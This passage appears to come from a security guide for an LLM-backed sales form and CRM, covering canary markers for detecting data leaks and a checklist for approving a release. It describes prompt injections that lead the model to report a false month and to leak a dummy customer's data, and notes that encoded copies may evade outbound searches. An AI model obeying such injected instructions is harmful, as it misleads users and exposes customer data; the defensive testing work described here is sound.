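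A dummy customer with a marker can also stay in the live CRM, with an alert if the marker appears in outgoing mail or web requests. Some commercial markers contact a server when someone opens the file that contains them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that these markers fail if the thief is offline or a service strips out the active content, which often happens when someone gives a file to a language model. Searching the company's outgoing traffic avoids that problem, though an encoded copy may get past the search.

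### When the work is done

A reviewer can approve one specific version of the system when all of these are true:

1. Every line of a saved context matches a row in the input table.
2. Every outbound channel has an entry for who chooses its destination, and the marker tests cover it.
3. Every "cannot" statement has a test, which fails when someone removes the control.
4. The hostile stub can't get any forbidden action through, even when a check crashes.
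5. Every result that depends on the model comes with the number of tries, the number of successes, the highest compatible rate and the model version.
6. A named person has accepted each remaining risk, such as a salesperson believing a false claim in a summary.
7. Someone is responsible for noticing each change that would reopen the threat model.

The list allows some injections to succeed. If the model follows an injected instruction to report an earlier month in 9 out of 300 tests, the reviewer can still approve the form, because the visitor gains at most 15 points and could have gained them by lying. But if the dummy customer's marker appears in even one email to a visitor, the form isn't ready.
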